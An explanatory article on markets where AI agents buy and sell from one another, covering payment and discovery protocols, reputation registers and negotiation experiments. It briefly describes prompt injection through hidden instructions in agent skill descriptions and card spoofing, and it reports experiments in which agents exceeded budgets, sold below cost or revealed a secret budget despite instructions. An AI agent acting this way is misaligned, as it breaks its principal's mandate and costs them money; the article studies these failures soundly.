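# Markets in which AI agents trade with one another: discovery, negotiation, machine speed and circuit breakers

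## What a market without human participants is

An agent-to-agent market is one in which AI agents are both buyers and sellers and no person approves individual deals. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model joined to a conventional program that keeps the model running and on task. On the venues open in 2026, agents mostly buy data, web searches, computing time and small jobs that other software can do, and a single purchase may cost a cent.

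Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose money it spends. Before the agent starts work, the principal sets a mandate, meaning limits such as a budget, permitted goods and a price ceiling. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) states that the agent must in return put the principal's interests first, so it should cooperate with another agent only where both sides gain. People therefore remain in these markets as principals. They supply the goals and the money and bear the losses, but they no longer look at each deal.

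The attraction of trading through agents is lower cost. Finding a seller, haggling, drawing up terms and checking the result all take time, and for a six-dollar job, an employee's time can easily cost more than the job. Economists cited in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* have speculated that agents could cut these transaction costs dramatically.

Payment has been one obstacle. Existing payment systems rely on a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation of AP2, an open protocol for payments by agents. When an agent starts the payment, the merchant cannot easily tell whether the customer authorised it, and it is unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the standards body FIDO Alliance, likewise says that today's infrastructure does little to support people delegating authority to software.

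### One deal from start to finish

Suppose a consulting firm asks its research agent for a survey of battery recycling, and the agent finds a 40-page technical report in Japanese. The agent could try to translate the report itself, but specialised translation agents have glossaries for the field and charge little. The firm's mandate allows the agent to buy translations, spending up to $8 on any one document and $60 a month on all outside services.

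The deal begins with discovery. The research agent searches a discovery registry, a directory of agents and services, and draws up a shortlist. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), the buyer has to establish that the seller has the right capabilities, enough resources and time, and an acceptable cost. An employee used to do this by asking colleagues, reading agencies' websites and looking at reviews.

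Then the two agents bargain. The translation agent asks $9, which is above the ceiling. The research agent offers $5 and a later deadline, and they settle on $6. An employee used to ask two or three agencies for quotes and decide when one was good enough to stop looking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes this stage as a new opportunity, because agents built on language models can discuss a job interactively before either side commits. Many deals involve no bargaining. Base's *Accepting payments*, a guide for developers who want their agents to charge other agents, uses the example of a market-data service with a fixed price of $0.01 per request.

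When people did the trading, a manager signed a purchase order and the accounts department paid the invoice some weeks later. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls for contracts between agents to state how each performance requirement will be verified and to impose automatic penalties for breach. It also calls for protections for the seller, including compensation if the buyer cancels.

A draft technical standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, turns a small part of this into code that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Either side may propose the price. The buyer then moves that amount into escrow, where neither party can spend it. The transfer fails if the recorded price differs from the one the buyer expected, so the seller cannot raise the price at the last moment. Settlement, the completed transfer of money, happens only when the escrow pays out.

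The translation agent now does the work and submits it, and somebody has to check it. At the consulting firm an editor would once have read the translation and rung the agency about errors. Under *ERC-8183* the decision belongs to a single "evaluator", whom the buyer appoints when creating the job:

- If the evaluator accepts the work, the escrow pays the seller.
- If the evaluator rejects it, the buyer gets the money back.
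- If the evaluator does nothing before the job expires, the buyer can also reclaim the money.

These rules favour the buyer. A seller who has delivered sound work earns nothing if the evaluator stays silent. The standard also lets the buyer act as the evaluator, so a dishonest buyer could reject a good translation and recover its $6. An independent evaluator takes that decision away from the buyer, but both sides must then trust the evaluator.

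Checking is also hard. The research agent can confirm that all 40 pages are there and that the figures match the original. Whether the translator chose the right chemical terms is harder for it to judge, since it went to a specialist because it was less sure of such things. The seller may also have hired help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes delegation as recursive, since an agent may have the task of finding other agents for parts of a job. The consulting firm would then be paying indirectly for work by agents that its own agent never dealt with.

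Very small purchases take fewer steps. They usually go through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request with a digital dollar token, without an account. The buyer sends a request, the seller's server responds with a demand for payment, and the buyer pays. An intermediary called a facilitator verifies the payment, submits it to the blockchain and covers the network fee. The server delivers only after the payment settles, so a buyer who receives something worthless has already paid for it. When a purchase costs only a cent, the sensible response is probably to switch sellers.

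### Three kinds of trade that look similar

A shopping assistant may search a hundred shops, compare prices and fill the basket, but if its user then looks at the basket and clicks "buy", a person has approved the deal. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats this as a separate mode, "human present", in which the user sees the finished purchase and explicitly approves it. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose.

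The term "app store for AI agents" can mean a place where people browse descriptions of agents and install or hire one. Erik Reppel, the creator of x402, uses it to mean a store in which the agents are the customers. He calls the directory Agentic.Market an "app store for agents", according to The Block's *Coinbase-incubated x402 protocol unveils app-store for AI bots* (2026). The same listing can serve a person one minute and an agent the next, so it makes more sense to classify each deal than each website.

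Algorithmic trading is the closest existing example of a market without human participants. On stock exchanges, programs have long traded with one another without a person approving each order. Tomašev and colleagues mainly compare AI agent markets to high-frequency trading, in which programs respond to market signals within fractions of a second. They note that these programs are far simpler than the AI agents they have in mind. A bigger difference is that one share in a company is as good as another, so a buyer on an exchange doesn't have to find a seller, discuss a job or inspect goods.

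The order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. Say the cheapest offers to sell a share are 100 shares at $10.02, 300 at $10.05 and 500 at $10.20. Someone who buys 100 shares pays $10.02 each. Someone who buys 600 takes all of the first two offers and 200 shares from the third, paying about $10.10 on average, and the next buyer pays $10.20. Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. This book has little of it. A market maker is a trader, usually a firm, that keeps offers on both sides of the book and earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices. Its offers supply much of the liquidity, so if it withdraws them, an order of the same size moves the price further.

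The market for translations has no order book. Each job differs, and the buyer picks a particular seller and either negotiates the price or takes it from a price list. Liquidity in a looser sense is still the number of translation agents that could take the job now at roughly the usual price. The boundary with algorithmic trading is not fixed. If AI agents replaced all the traders on an exchange, the exchange would meet the definition of an agent-to-agent market. Bargaining between personal assistants could also become more like algorithmic trading, since Tomašev and colleagues think that competition for better deals could push it to ever higher speeds, a prospect they call high-frequency negotiation.

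### A budget approved, 5,000 purchases not

A standing budget is a harder case. A principal puts $50 into an agent's wallet at the start of the month, and the agent spends it on 5,000 one-cent purchases, about one every nine minutes. The principal looks at none of them, but one could argue that the principal approved them all in advance.

That uses the word too broadly. To approve a single deal, a person must be able to refuse that purchase, from that seller, at that price, before it happens. The principal here knew none of those details. AP2 makes the same distinction. In its "human not present" mode, the user approves only a set of constraints, and the agent later signs for the actual purchase with its own cryptographic key. (AP2 uses "mandate" in a narrower, more technical sense than the one above, for the signed records themselves, including the record of a finished purchase.) AP2 is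 stricter than the $50 wallet, though, because its rules stop an agent from using one set of approved constraints for several purchases. The wallet is closer to an example in OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*, where a developer loads 10 USDC (about ten dollars) and the agent spends it over hundreds of calls in a day.

The buying side of the case therefore passes the test, but the selling side may not. If all 5,000 purchases are requests to a weather database at a posted price, the seller is ordinary software that answers every paid request the same way and decides nothing. AP2 classes a merchant as "agentic" if a language model handles its communication or processing, and as "non-agentic" if fixed code does everything. With a non-agentic seller, the case is automated purchasing, however little the principal supervises it. It becomes agent-to-agent trade when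 the sellers are AI agents that take on jobs under mandates from their own principals.

The budget limits the principal's loss to $50. But unless the mandate also limits the rate of spending, the agent could spend the whole sum in a minute, and thousands of other agents could spend their own small budgets just as quickly.

### Two venues that opened in 2026

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a test version of its OKX AI marketplace on 30 June 2026. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reports that fifty early providers had taken part in a private trial. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), developers list agents with their services and prices in one half of the marketplace, and agents post jobs and look for other agents to do them in the other half. Complex jobs use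 escrow and standardised services use instant payment per call, both in stablecoins (digital tokens that their issuers tie to the dollar). Each agent keeps one identity, so its reputation builds up across all its work.

Agents may also judge disputes. According to *Okx Agent Task*, a summary of OKX's task software in the independent directory Claude Code Marketplaces, evaluator agents decide contested jobs by submitting sealed votes and then revealing them, which makes it hard to copy another agent's vote. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* adds that a partner company, GenLayer, is contributing technology for resolving contract disputes.

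People can also be customers of OKX AI. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that OKX expects developers to offer AI tools there that others can use without building their own. Some of its deals will therefore be between agents, while others will resemble app store purchases.

Agentic.Market, which the American exchange Coinbase opened on 20 April 2026, is a directory of services that accept x402 payments. *Introducing Agentic.Market* (Prince and Organ, 2026) describes a website for people and a separate interface through which agents can search, compare and start using services without anyone configuring them. Both show the same data, including prices, the number of calls and the number of different payers. The directory automatically adds a service that has switched on the discovery function when Coinbase's facilitator processes a payment to it.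 Most of the services listed at launch are familiar web services, such as Google Maps, Bloomberg and OpenAI. On the test above, much of the trade through Agentic.Market therefore has an agent only on the buying side, if at all.

Smaller experiments exist too. Lane (2026), in *Hagglebee*, presents a classifieds board on which AI agents post the advertisements, for goods, services and tickets.

### The "sandbox economy"

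Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. Someone may plan a sandbox economy, for instance to experiment safely, or it may arise spontaneously as many people adopt agents. Permeability is the degree to which events in the agent economy and the human economy can affect each other.

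*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a clear example of a planned and sealed market. It is an open-source simulation in which agents for invented consumers and businesses search, negotiate and trade, so nobody loses money if prices collapse. OKX AI and Agentic.Market are both highly permeable, because their agents spend money with outside value and many of the sellers are ordinary companies. Their origin is harder to classify. OKX designed its marketplace, with rules for identity, escrow and disputes, while Agentic.Market is more spontaneous, since its catalogue grows from the payments that pass through it. But nobody planned the wider economy to which both belong, which fits what Tomašev and colleagues expect without a change of course, a vast agent economy that is spontaneous and probably permeable.

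"Virtual Agent Economies" concedes that a fully spontaneous and fully permeable "sandbox", one that nobody designed and that is completely open to the human economy, is simply AI agents taking part in the existing economy. The word describes this case poorly, since a sandbox in software normally means a closed test environment, but the paper keeps it as a reminder of the alternatives. Its main concern about permeability is contagion, because a crisis among agents in a permeable economy can become a crisis for people. No single company can set the degree of permeability, which results from the choices of everyone who connects an agent to real money.

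Complete isolation would not help either, since agents that could never deal with the outside world would be useless to their principals. Tomašev and colleagues instead suggest a partial barrier: a special currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange into ordinary money. Neither of the two venues has such a barrier, and both settle in tokens that holders can turn into dollars.

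## How agents find one another

Each entry in a discovery registry gives at least the name of an agent or service and an address where software can send it requests. The research agent in the translation example also has to know which translation agents exist, what each one offers, whether the agent at the address is the one in the listing, and whether earlier customers got good work. Establishing identity and past conduct is much harder than listing agents and their services, which is fairly easy.

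*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working document for a possible internet standard, notes that discovery can happen before a task begins, for instance from a file of known sellers, or during it, when the agent finds it needs something and searches. Searching mid-task is riskier because no person has had a chance to check the seller.

### One lookup under the Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different developers describe themselves and assign one another work. Google published it in April 2025. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, and the project moved on 17 August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts other agent standards.

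The protocol relies on the agent card, a structured text file that describes one agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a card to contain a name, a description, a version number, a list of skills, the file formats the agent accepts and returns, the optional features it supports, and at least one address. The card may also name the organisation behind the agent, set login requirements and carry digital signatures. It has no standard field for price, ratings or the AI model the agent runs on.

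If the translation agent uses A2A, the lookup goes as follows:

1. The research agent gets the seller's domain name, from a registry or from its own settings.
2. It requests a file called agent-card.json from a fixed folder on that domain. Anyone can read the file without logging in, because otherwise new customers could not find the agent.
3. If the card carries a signature, the research agent should fetch the signer's public key and check that nobody has altered the card since the signing.
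4. It reads the skills. Each has a name, a description and some tags, such as "Japanese" and "chemistry".
5. It chooses an address. The card lists addresses in the seller's order of preference, each with a message format and a protocol version, and the research agent must take the first one it supports.
6. It obtains any login details by a route outside A2A, then sends a message with the Japanese report and its request.
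7. The translation agent either replies directly or opens a task with its own identification number. The task moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". If the translation agent needs an answer first, perhaps about the deadline, it sets the state to "input required". The finished translation comes back attached to the task.

The two agents can discuss the price in these messages, but payment runs through a separate protocol.

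Step 4 requires interpretation because, as Ghumare points out in the second part of the guide, A2A gives skills no fixed meaning. A language model or the developer's own rules must decide whether "technical translation" covers battery chemistry. The skill descriptions also go into the buyer's model as text, so a malicious seller can hide instructions in them.

Step 3 offers only limited protection. An attacker can copy a respected translator's card and change only the address to divert the work and the money. The translator's signature would expose the change, but the attacker can sign the altered card with its own key, and the buyer still has to decide whether to trust that key's owner.

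Few companies publish cards so far. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes a test of 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer services to other software. Of these, 20,185 responded, and only 65 providers had a card. Fifteen of the 65 kept it at an address that A2A abandoned in 2025, where an up-to-date client will not look. The catalogue covers web services in general, so the test may have missed agents from small developers.

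### Where to keep the listing

A seller can publish a card on its own domain without anyone's permission, and control of a known domain is some evidence of identity. But the buyer must already know the domain name, and the card contains only what the seller chose to put there. Buyers effectively can't find a new translation agent at an unknown domain until someone else lists it.

A catalogue run by one company solves the search problem. Google Cloud made its Agent Registry generally available on 18 June 2026, with support for A2A 1.0, according to its *Agent Registry release notes*. OKX AI and Agentic.Market are also company catalogues. The company running a catalogue can check sellers before admitting them and record what happens afterwards, as Agentic.Market does by counting calls and payers. How well companies do this varies, and the x402 catalogue contains dead and duplicate listings.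 Buyers have to trust the company's records, and a seller that moves to another catalogue may have to leave its history behind.

A shared register on a blockchain has no single owner. Anyone who pays the network fee can add an entry, including people a company would have turned away. Everyone can read all the entries, and nobody can erase the record.

The designs can be combined, since a blockchain entry can point to an A2A card, but there is no common way to search them. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery*, a 2025 guide, said the protocol had no standard interface for registries. In April 2026, Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* included consolidating registry projects in the roadmap. Ghumare still found no standard registry in September.

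### The three registers of ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard that proposes three shared registers for Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

The identity register gives each agent a numbered token, which links to a file with the agent's name, description and service addresses. The token's owner can sell it or give it away like any other digital collectible.

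The reputation register lets any blockchain address rate an agent, except those belonging to the agent's owner and authorised operators. A rating is a number with up to two labels for what it measures, and it can link to a longer review that includes proof of payment. A buyer chooses which reviewers and labels to count, and the register returns the average, with no official score.

Through the validation register, an agent can ask a named validator to check an individual piece of work. The validator might rerun the computation, with a deposit at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof of what the agent ran. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, reports that the developers withdrew the register for rework and that the official deployment still lacked it in September.

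A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, acknowledges that the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless, and that fake identities can still inflate ratings. The draft required the seller to authorise each reviewer. The live version dropped this rule, which lets strangers post ratings but also stops sellers from blocking reviews from unhappy customers.

### What the registers contain

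For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 173,473 registrations and every rating on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the linked files and gathered data on fees and x402 payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
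| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a deal | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones go | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

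Only about 12,000 entries, or 7% of the total, have both a valid file and a service. The number of working agents may be lower, because this figure counts the services that files declare, whether or not they respond. Many entries were created in bulk, and on Ethereum, 446 transactions created 48% of them. Entries created together don't always have the same owner, since some platforms register agents for their customers. The platform Nookplot, for example, appears to have received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all on to separate addresses. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations and little activity.

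The ratings are worse, and averaging them is meaningless, because some reviewers score from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100 under the same label, and several hundred entries recorded as ratings on Base are revenue figures. Almost no ratings come with proof that the reviewer dealt with the agent. Reviewers might have left the proof out, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of dollar-token payment that x402 mostly uses, and found that only 6.2% had.

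Researchers looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and grouping wallets that led back to the same source. This method could flag innocent people, because customers who withdraw from the same exchange may share a funding source without knowing one another. Coincidence is less likely in the largest groups, whose wallets reviewed long series of agents using the same scores and labels. Some of these reviews could come from automated monitoring rather than fraud, but they still do not reflect the experience of independent customers.

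The flagged ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, counting only agents that also had unflagged ratings. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

### One operator with 50 identities

People protect their reputations partly because they cannot easily take on a new identity. But an agent's operator can create new wallets for free. Each wallet counts as a separate reviewer, so the operator can post favorable reviews of its own agent or sell them to others.

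Suppose a translation agent has 20 honest ratings that average 65 out of 100, and buyers' agents shortlist only sellers with an average of at least 90. The agent's operator creates 50 wallets and uses each one to rate the agent 100. The new average is (20 × 65 + 50 × 100) ÷ 70, which is exactly 90. At the median fees in the table, the 50 ratings cost about 14 cents on Base or $2.75 on Ethereum, plus a little to fund the wallets.

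The operator needs 50 wallets only if buyers ignore scores above 100 and count each wallet once. The live register enforces neither rule, so a single rating of 590 would have the same effect. Among other changes, Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median so that a few extreme values cannot move the score. The median does not help against 50 wallets, because 50 of the 70 ratings are then fake and the median is 100.

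A marketplace could charge for identities. At $5 per reviewer, the scheme costs $250, which may be more than a higher score is worth. But an honest customer who has bought one $6 translation would also have to pay $5 to rate it, and most would not bother. If only four honest customers paid, and their ratings still averaged 65, the operator would need 10 fake ratings to reach 90, at a cost of $50. A high fee can therefore make manipulation cheaper by driving away honest raters.

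With staked deposits, each reviewer locks up money, say $20, and loses it if a challenger proves fraud. An operator running 50 reviewers must then lock up $1,000, but gets it back if no challenge succeeds. If the operator had a 10% chance of losing it all, the expected loss would be $100. An honest newcomer also has to lock up $20 and could lose it through a mistaken or malicious challenge. Deposits work best where a fault is easy to prove. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, a developer describes AgentChain, a system in which a worker locks up collateral before delivering a computation. A challenger and the worker narrow their dispute to a single step, which the system can check, and the loser forfeits the deposit. A dispute about whether a translation reads well, or whether two wallets have the same owner, can't be narrowed to a step like that.

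Ratings could instead be weighted by how much the reviewer has paid the agent. The 20 honest customers paid $6 each, for a total of $120. To reach 90, the operator's wallets would have to pay $300, but the money would go to the operator's own agent, so the operator could reuse the same few dollars 50 times. The operator would lose only the fees, which would total $15 at a 5% marketplace commission. Payment weighting is a better defence against a rival who wants to lower the score, since the rival's money goes to the victim. It also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because a few sales carry little weight. A seller of one-cent database lookups would need 600 sales to match the weight of one $6 translation.

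Grouping reviewers by funding source would help most in this example. If the 50 wallets count as one reviewer, the average rises only from 65 to about 67. But the operator would then look for separate funding sources, and honest customers whose wallets all came from one platform would share a single vote.

These schemes may not yet be worth much effort. Xiong and colleagues estimate that the median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in x402 payments, though that is still 259 times the cost of a rating.

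Honest ratings can also go out of date. An operator can replace the model behind an agent while the agent's name, address and score stay the same. Singh notes that an operator can also sell the identity, which transfers the reputation to the buyer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an identity should tie together the operator, address, model or software version, permitted tasks and record of past behaviour. A registry could then show separate ratings for each version. But resetting ratings after every update would penalise sellers who improve their agents, and would let sellers erase bad ratings by making a trivial change.

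### The registry as gatekeeper

Whoever ranks the listings decides which sellers a buyer's agent considers. If a catalogue holds 200 translation agents and buyers' agents read only the top ten results, the other 190 get no work through it, however good they are. Sellers will write their listings to rank well. Ghumare already compares the example requests in an agent card to product copy, because agents read the skills section when they decide where to send work. A company that runs a catalogue and sells its own services there could also rank them first.

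Ranking services can still hold this power when the data is public. Anyone can build a ranking from a blockchain register, and Xiong and colleagues mention one service, Helixa, that ignores the raw average and calculates its own score. If most buyers relied on one such service, it would be as much a gatekeeper as a company with its own catalogue.

Ranking can also send too many agents to the same provider. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) observes that agent protocols cover tools, payment and identity but do not decide who gets a scarce resource. If the top-ranked translator can handle ten jobs at a time and a thousand agents choose it at once, most of them must wait or search again.

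The same power lets the company running a registry delist a faulty agent within minutes, either alone or as part of a wider halt. But delisting mainly keeps new customers away. Agents that have saved its address can keep sending it work and money unless the company also controls access or payment. A wrongly delisted seller may lose most of its new business before anyone hears its appeal.

On a blockchain, each search service decides for itself whether to hide an agent. A proposal for another Ethereum standard would let each participant endorse or refuse other agents, and a participant's refusal would override others' endorsements only in its own decisions. No central operator could then shut out a competitor, but a dangerous agent would keep trading with everyone who had not yet refused it.

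Under any of these designs, exclusion lasts only as long as the operator cannot easily return under a new name. Exclusion is also hard to use when the fault is in a widely used AI model, because the registry would need to find every agent built on that model, and the standard A2A card does not record which model an agent uses.

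## How agents bargain, and what experiments found

Once a buyer's agent has found a seller, the two have to agree on a price. Suppose the buyer would pay at most $0.90 for a data service and the seller would accept no less than $0.40. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal, and economists call this span the bargaining range. The total gain from the deal, called the surplus, is $0.50, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At $0.75, the seller gains $0.35, or 70% of the surplus, and the buyer gains $0.15.

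Each side has a reason to hide its reservation price. A seller that knew the buyer would pay up to $0.90 could hold out for $0.89. But hiding reservation prices can prevent worthwhile deals. If the seller insists on $0.60, it loses a buyer who would have paid $0.55, along with the $0.15 of surplus from that trade. Aldridge traces this problem to a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. They showed that when a buyer and a seller have private, independent valuations whose possible ranges overlap, no trading procedure can complete every worthwhile deal while keeping participation voluntary, giving both sides a reason to be honest, and needing no outside subsidy. More capable agents face the same limit because they still have private information.

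A conventional pricing program stores its price ceiling as a number and rejects anything above it. An agent built on a language model bargains by writing messages. Its developer gives the model instructions that describe the product, budget, goal and etiquette. Whenever the other side replies, the model receives these instructions again, together with the conversation so far, and writes the next message. The message may contain an offer, an argument for a lower price or an acceptance. Other software, or a second model, then identifies the price currently offered and whether the two sides have agreed.

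This arrangement has weaknesses that the pricing program lacks. The model writes its messages from the same text that contains its secret budget, and only an instruction keeps the budget secret. The ceiling is also only an instruction, which the model may fail to follow. And because models differ in how well they handle numbers and resist pressure, two agents with identical instructions can get quite different prices.

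### Strong agents against weak ones

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how much the choice of model matters. Their main experiment used 50 products drawn at random from a set of 100 real vehicles, electronic devices and real estate listings. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated because such costs are often not public. The buyer made the first offer, and the two bargained for up to 30 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o extracted the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted, walked away or wanted to continue. Nine models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families played both roles against one another and against themselves.

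Every product came with five buyer budgets. For a car with a retail price of $30,000 and a cost of $24,000, they would be $36,000, $30,000, $27,000, $24,000 and $19,200. With a budget of $24,000, the only price the buyer can afford that also covers the seller's cost is $24,000. With a budget of $19,200 there is no such price, so the right result is no deal.

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. The seller's model affected discounts more than the buyer's did. Average discounts from a GPT-3.5 seller differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, whereas a GPT-3.5 buyer's discount varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller's model. Within the Qwen family, larger models got better deals in both roles.

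Holding out for a high price did not always raise total profit. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per completed sale but closed few sales, while GPT-3.5 and two Qwen models closed many at thin margins. GPT-4.1 did fairly well on both margin and number of sales, and made 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5.

Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weak agent costs its principal by comparing 39 negotiations that seven pairings of models had all completed, with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. Zhu and colleagues treat the sellers' figure as lost earnings, but it is a fall in price, and profit falls by a larger proportion because the seller's cost stays the same. On the $30,000 car, a 14% lower price would cut a $6,000 profit by $4,200. The baseline deals averaged about $1.4 million,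 so these percentages probably reflect mostly expensive property and may not hold for small purchases.

Some agents also broke their instructions outright:

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

No buyer overspent when its budget covered the retail price. Overspending occurred only at the three tighter budgets, including the one that allowed no sensible deal, so it would probably be less common in ordinary shopping. But o3 bargained best and still overspent more often than GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that an agent's bargaining skill doesn't ensure that it will follow instructions.

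Several models sometimes paid more than the retail price when given generous budgets. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked early on what the buyer could spend. The buyer disclosed its budget, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary, and the seller then quoted a price near that figure. Buyers with larger budgets also settled sooner, and the average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the most and least favourable budgets. Part of that gap is automatic, since a buyer with $27,000 cannot agree to pay $29,000.

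Other negotiations reached the 30-round limit without finishing because weaker buyers with low budgets kept asking for reductions after the seller had stated its final price. Each round uses paid computing time. The cost is small in one conversation, but an agent with thousands of deals to make could waste a lot of computing time.

The failures suggest keeping the principal's true limit out of the agent's instructions. In the translation example, the firm could tell its research agent to aim for $6 and have the payment software block anything above $8. The agent then couldn't reveal the $8 limit or pay more than that, but it might still agree to a price that the software would block.

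### Claude agents in an office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods, whereas nobody owned or wanted the products in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices and in what negotiating style. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted advertisements, made offers and closed deals in the office's chat system without consulting anyone.

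Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus markets were honored, and participants did not learn which market it was until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

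Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. Comparing sales of the same item across the four markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus sellers received $2.68 more than Haiku sellers and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap is about an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimated price gaps could be somewhat too large, because the agents chose their trading partners and Opus may have found better ones.

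Weaker sellers lost money in both experiments, but the results for buyers differed. A weak buyer paid at most about 2% more in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues and about 12% more in the office experiment. The office gap may be larger because used goods have no retail price to limit what a seller can ask.

People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. They also ranked the sets of purchases and sales from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference for Opus. But a principal outside an experiment has even less information, because nobody shows them what another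 agent would have got for the same bike.

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and some asked their agents to be nice, so the result may not apply to a market of strangers.

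Short instructions caused mistakes that had nothing to do with bargaining. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, while negotiating for one colleague to spend a day with another's dog, talked as though it were a person moving into a new home. Neither mistake did much harm, but an agent could do a lot of harm by inventing a fact about a product.

### Hundreds of agents in one market

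In a larger market, an agent also has to decide whom to bargain with. *Magentic Marketplace*, the sealed simulation mentioned earlier, covers the whole process from search to payment. Researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built it and ran it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Assistant agents act for customers who want a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and service agents act for the businesses, whose prices and features they know.

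A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant searches the catalogue, which returns names and descriptions. The assistant then asks some of the restaurants about their dishes, prices and amenities. A restaurant can reply in plain text or send a structured proposal that lists the items, quantities and prices. The assistant completes the deal by paying for a proposal.

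The researchers scored each purchase by the formula

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the requested items, so a meal that costs $11 on average is worth $22 to the customer. A customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant scores $12, and one who pays $9 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating scores −$9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores. It measures only the customers' share of the surplus, so it falls when a business negotiates a higher price.

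Under ordinary keyword search, the leading companies' models achieved more consumer welfare than either choosing at random among businesses that offered the right items or choosing the cheapest of them without checking amenities. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Good search therefore made a large difference, and conversation could not fully make up for its absence. A weaker open model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes stopped before paying or bought from one business after another.

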